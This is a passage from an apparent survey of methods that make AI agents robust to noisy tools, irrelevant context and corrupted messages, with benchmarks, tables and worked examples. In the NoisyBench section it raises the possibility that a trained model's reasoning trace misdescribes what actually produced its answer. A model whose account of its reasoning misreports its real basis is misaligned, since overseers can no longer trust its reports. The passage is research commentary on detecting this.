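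A safer clean-up step would write "Ship [quantity missing] units by Friday", since placeholders helped models notice missing text in *AbsenceBench*. The agent should also keep the original message next to the rewrite, as the models in GSM-Noise do. If it passes on only the rewrite, no one can check it against the original.

### Training on noisy tools

Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRobustBench*, borrowed a method from robotics, where engineers vary conditions such as friction in a simulator so that a robot can cope with the real world. They altered 199 tool-calling tasks in 22 ways, and linked each kind of alteration to a reported software fault or a published study. Typos and paraphrases lowered each of the 21 models' scores by less than 5 percentage points. Misleading names and descriptions of tools lowered scores by about 40 points on average, and an error message after the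 first tool call lowered them by about 30. Larger models did not reliably lose fewer points.

The team then trained Qwen2.5-3B with reinforcement learning on about 4,000 noisy examples instead of the usual clean ones. They left error messages out of these examples to see whether training on other kinds of noise would also help with error messages. The table shows the model's accuracy.

| Test tasks | No tool training | Clean training | Noisy training |
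|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 60.8% | 63.8% | 64.3% |
| Typos and paraphrases | 59.4% | 61.8% | 63.4% |
| Duplicate or similar tools | 41.3% | 49.5% | 49.6% |
| Misleading tool names and descriptions | 16.2% | 18.8% | 31.2% |
| Error after the first call | 37.1% | 32.3% | 41.2% |

Accuracy after an error was 8.9 points higher with noisy training than with clean training, although the noisy training contained no such errors. The researchers attribute the gain to persistence. The model with noisy training gave up without a second call in about 240 runs, compared with 380 for the model with clean training. But clean training seems to have made the model worse at handling errors than it was before, so about half of the 8.9 points may be harm that noisy training avoided.

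Training with noise works best on the kinds of noise it includes. In one experiment, a noisy training set without misleading tool descriptions raised accuracy on tasks that had them from 18.8% to 23.0%, while a set of the same size that included them raised it to 30.3%.

Persistence can also be risky. The benchmark gives full credit for calling the right tool again, whatever the error was. But if a supplier's system accepts an order for 15 units and then times out, an agent that retries may order 15 more. This training also doesn't prepare an agent for a false result that looks normal, since every tool error in the benchmark is visible.

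### Training for the same choice in two versions

Tajdini, Kaur and Qi (October 2026) argue in *One Task, Many Interfaces* that a model trained on varied examples can still rely on a shortcut, such as a familiar tool name, that fails in a new version of the task. This can happen even when the model learns every version it sees, because the training scores each version separately. Their method adds a penalty when the model chooses differently in two equivalent versions.

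The method first replaces tool names with neutral labels such as "function_01", so the model has to read the descriptions. It then creates a second version with new labels, a different order and an inferior copy of each tool. The software that creates the second version keeps track of which tools correspond. If the model chooses tool $a$ with probability $q(a)$ in the first version and $p(a)$ in the second, the penalty is

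$$\sum_a p(a)\log\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$$

Suppose the model chooses between two tools and picks the right one with probability 0.9 in the first version and 0.6 in the second. The penalty is about 0.31. It would be zero if the probabilities matched.

Tajdini and colleagues tested function calling on models with 3 and 4 billion parameters. Changes absent from training cut the accuracy of an ordinarily trained agent by nearly 25%. The method recovered 10.5% without reducing accuracy on the original tools, but more than half of the loss remained. Training with the full method also takes more computation, because the model has to produce a separate set of responses for the second version.

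The penalty covers only the model's choice of tool, not the details it enters, so an agent that uses the same tool to order 15 units in one version and 50 in the other incurs no penalty. The method also works only when both versions should lead to the same action. Training an agent to treat "ship 15 units" and "ship 50 units" alike would teach it to ignore the quantity.

### Rewarding the use of helpful information

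Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards a model only for a correct answer. Lee and colleagues, who used NoisyBench to measure the harm from irrelevant material, added a reward for identifying helpful information in the model's reasoning trace. The table compares Qwen3-4B's average scores under the two training methods on problems with NoisyBench's three kinds of irrelevant material.

| | Random document | Unrelated chat | Hard negative (look-alike passage) |
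|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 35.7 | 34.8 | 24.6 |
| Prompting | 34.8 | 32.6 | 25.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 21.2 | 21.7 | 16.7 |
| Reward for the answer | 38.1 | 39.2 | 31.5 |
| Reward for the answer and the helpful information | 55.5 | 40.8 | 33.4 |

The 55.5 appears to be a mistake, because the averages are harmonic means of eleven scores and the scores in that row give 44.7. With that correction, the extra reward adds about 6.5 points with a random document and less than 2 points with the other two kinds. Lee and colleagues report that the extra reward also improves performance on clean problems.

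Fine-tuning made the model much worse here, though it helped in GSM-Noise. Lee and colleagues blame forgetting, in which new training damages what a model could already do. The tests also differ, since GSM-Noise trained and tested its models on the same kind of problem.

The new reward improves accuracy, but the study doesn't show that it improves faithfulness. After training, models set aside more of the irrelevant material in their traces, but those traces could still misdescribe what produced the answers. The reward might even reduce faithfulness if a model learns to write about the helpful passage while the irrelevant one still influences its answer. To find out, researchers could remove the passage the model dismisses in its trace and check whether the answer stays the same, then alter the passage it says it relies on and check whether the answer changes.

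This reward would not help with a corrupted order either, because an order such as "ship 50 units by Friday" looks like helpful information even when it is corrupted.

### Fetching the evidence again

A team of agents can repair a damaged message if one of them can get the information again. In their fault-injection study, Zhou and colleagues tested two kinds of protection in 1,098 runs. One protects actions by resending lost requests and discarding duplicates. The other protects evidence by checking whether a message is complete and consistent, and fetching the information again if it isn't.

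Of the 106 failures in unprotected runs, protecting actions fixed 72 and protecting evidence fixed the other 34. Protecting actions raised success from 0% to 100% when a request went missing or arrived twice. Protecting evidence raised it from 55.6% to 100% when part of the evidence was missing, and from 50.0% to 100% when the evidence referred to the wrong item. Discarding duplicates would also protect the shop from a persistent agent that orders twice.

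These perfect scores are for faults that break a stated requirement. A message that says 50 instead of 15 can have every required field and refer to the right product, so such a check might accept it. Success was also lower on a set of forum tasks, where protection raised it to 77.8%, from 44.4% for missing content and 33.3% for altered content. The success rate without any fault was also 77.8%, so protection removed all the measurable harm.

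Recovery depended on an undamaged route to the evidence. In the sequential layout, where evidence reaches the deciding agent by a single route, protection rescued all 18 runs when the fault affected only the first handoff, but none when the fault also affected the newly fetched evidence. The agents need to look up the evidence again because another copy of the corrupted evidence contains the same error.

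Protection can improve the record of a decision even when it doesn't change the result. In one test of the layout with an extra link, every unprotected run succeeded, but in 97.2% of them an agent accepted incorrect evidence. Protection eliminated these errors. This matters to anyone who later reads the record to learn why the team acted, although the study didn't test the agents' rationales.

The checks trigger a new lookup only when something looks wrong. Compared with looking everything up twice, this avoided two network requests in each clean run, or 13% to 15% of the total, without lowering the success rate.

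### Asking about the receiver before sending

A sender can also try to prevent a misreading. In *Prospective Interpretation Risk*, Yang, Deen and colleagues (2026) estimate, before a message is sent, how likely a particular receiver is to misunderstand it. One model might take "prioritise urgent cases" to mean the cases with the most severe symptoms, and another the cases that need attention soonest. To measure such differences, they showed messages to several models and asked each to pick the intended task from a list of similar ones. The rate of misreading varied by a factor of 4 to 13 between models.

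In one method, the sender writes four alternative versions of its message. A separate check discards any that change the task, including its conditions and constraints, and the sender picks the remaining version with the lowest expected risk. The method cut misreadings by 44%. Most of the gain came from a rewording that helped every receiver, so a sender could get much of that benefit without knowing anything about the receiver.

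The sender can also ask the receiver a test question to learn what kind of model it is. The question is worth asking only if the answer could change which message the sender picks, and if the expected benefit exceeds the cost:

$$\text{net value} = V_0 - V_{\text{ask}} - c$$

Here $V_0$ is the expected loss from misreadings without asking, $V_{\text{ask}}$ is the expected loss after asking, and $c$ is the cost of the question. Suppose the receiver is equally likely to be model A or model B. Wording 1 fails 2% of the time with A and 12% with B, while wording 2 fails 6% of the time with both. Without asking, the sender should choose wording 2 and accept a 6% failure rate. If it asks which model it faces, it can use wording 1 for A and wording 2 for B, which lowers the average failure rate to 4%. If a misreading costs \$100, the question is worth up to \$2. If one wording were better for both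 models, the question would be worth nothing.

In the experiments, asking questions lowered the rate of misreading only from 3.84% to 3.79%, with a question in 18.2% of cases. For every 10,000 messages, that is 1,820 questions to prevent five misreadings. Yang and colleagues also assume that the receiver is one of a known set of models. Their method can't help if the message is damaged after it leaves the sender or if the sender has the wrong facts.

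### Sorting facts from assumptions

In *Measuring and Improving Behavioral Consistency in Large Language Models*, Lee and Park (2026) have the model write down the information it is relying on before it decides, sorted into facts (given or verifiable), heuristics (inferred or assumed), and emotion (signals of value or priority). They suggest that without this step, a model may treat a guess as an observation.

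One study tested 26 models on decisions that students face, written in Korean, with more than 37,000 observations. Sorting into categories made repeated answers more alike in 29 of 31 comparisons. In the newer models, it also reduced how often a model reversed its decision after seeing its own previous answer, from 38.5% to 6.9%. About 45% of the improvement in consistency came from imposing a structure of any kind, rather than from the specific categories.

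Lee and Park state that their results don't show better decisions. They also kept the input the same, so they didn't directly test distortion. A lower rerun rate would make the effect of a distortion easier to detect, but the distortion could still flip just as many decisions.

Sorting facts from other content might help a model set aside an emotional story, but it is unlikely to catch a corrupted quantity. Given the message "ship 50 units by Friday", the model would list 50 as a fact even if it had been corrupted. The list would at least show an investigator which number the model had recorded, though not whether the decision depended on it.

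### Why more reasoning can't replace a second source

Suppose the manager asked for 15 units and the agent received "ship 50 units by Friday". Whatever the agent works out from the message alone, it can't learn more about the manager's order than the message contains. Information theory calls this the data-processing inequality. If $X$ is the intended quantity, $M$ is the message and $R$ is any reasoning based only on $M$, then

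$$I(X;R) \le I(X;M)$$

where $I$ measures how much one thing reveals about another. A longer reasoning trace may make better use of the message, but it can't add to it.

Reasoning can repair typos because ordinary spelling contains more information than a reader needs. Few words resemble "untis", so the agent can recover "units". Digits lack this redundancy. If 15 is changed to 50, the result is still a valid number, so the agent can't detect the error from the number alone. A manager could add redundancy by writing "15 units, in three boxes of five", which would let the agent spot a wrong total.

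Running the model again on the same message doesn't help. If the model orders 50 units in all 100 runs, the agreement shows only that it read the same number each time. Similarly, Zhou, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?*, found that when the worked examples in a prompt contained irrelevant or inaccurate reasoning, neither asking the model to correct itself nor taking the most common answer from several attempts helped much. Their proposed remedy requires an outside source to supply one clean example, which the model compares with the noisy ones.

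A second source adds information if its errors are independent of the first source's. Suppose a channel corrupts 2% of order quantities in ways that look normal. An agent with only the message acts on all of those errors. If it also has a separate record that is wrong equally often, both are wrong in only 0.04% of cases. Exactly one is wrong in 3.92% of cases, and the agent can notice the mismatch and ask. The drawback is that it has to query nearly 4% of orders, about twice as many as the channel corrupts.
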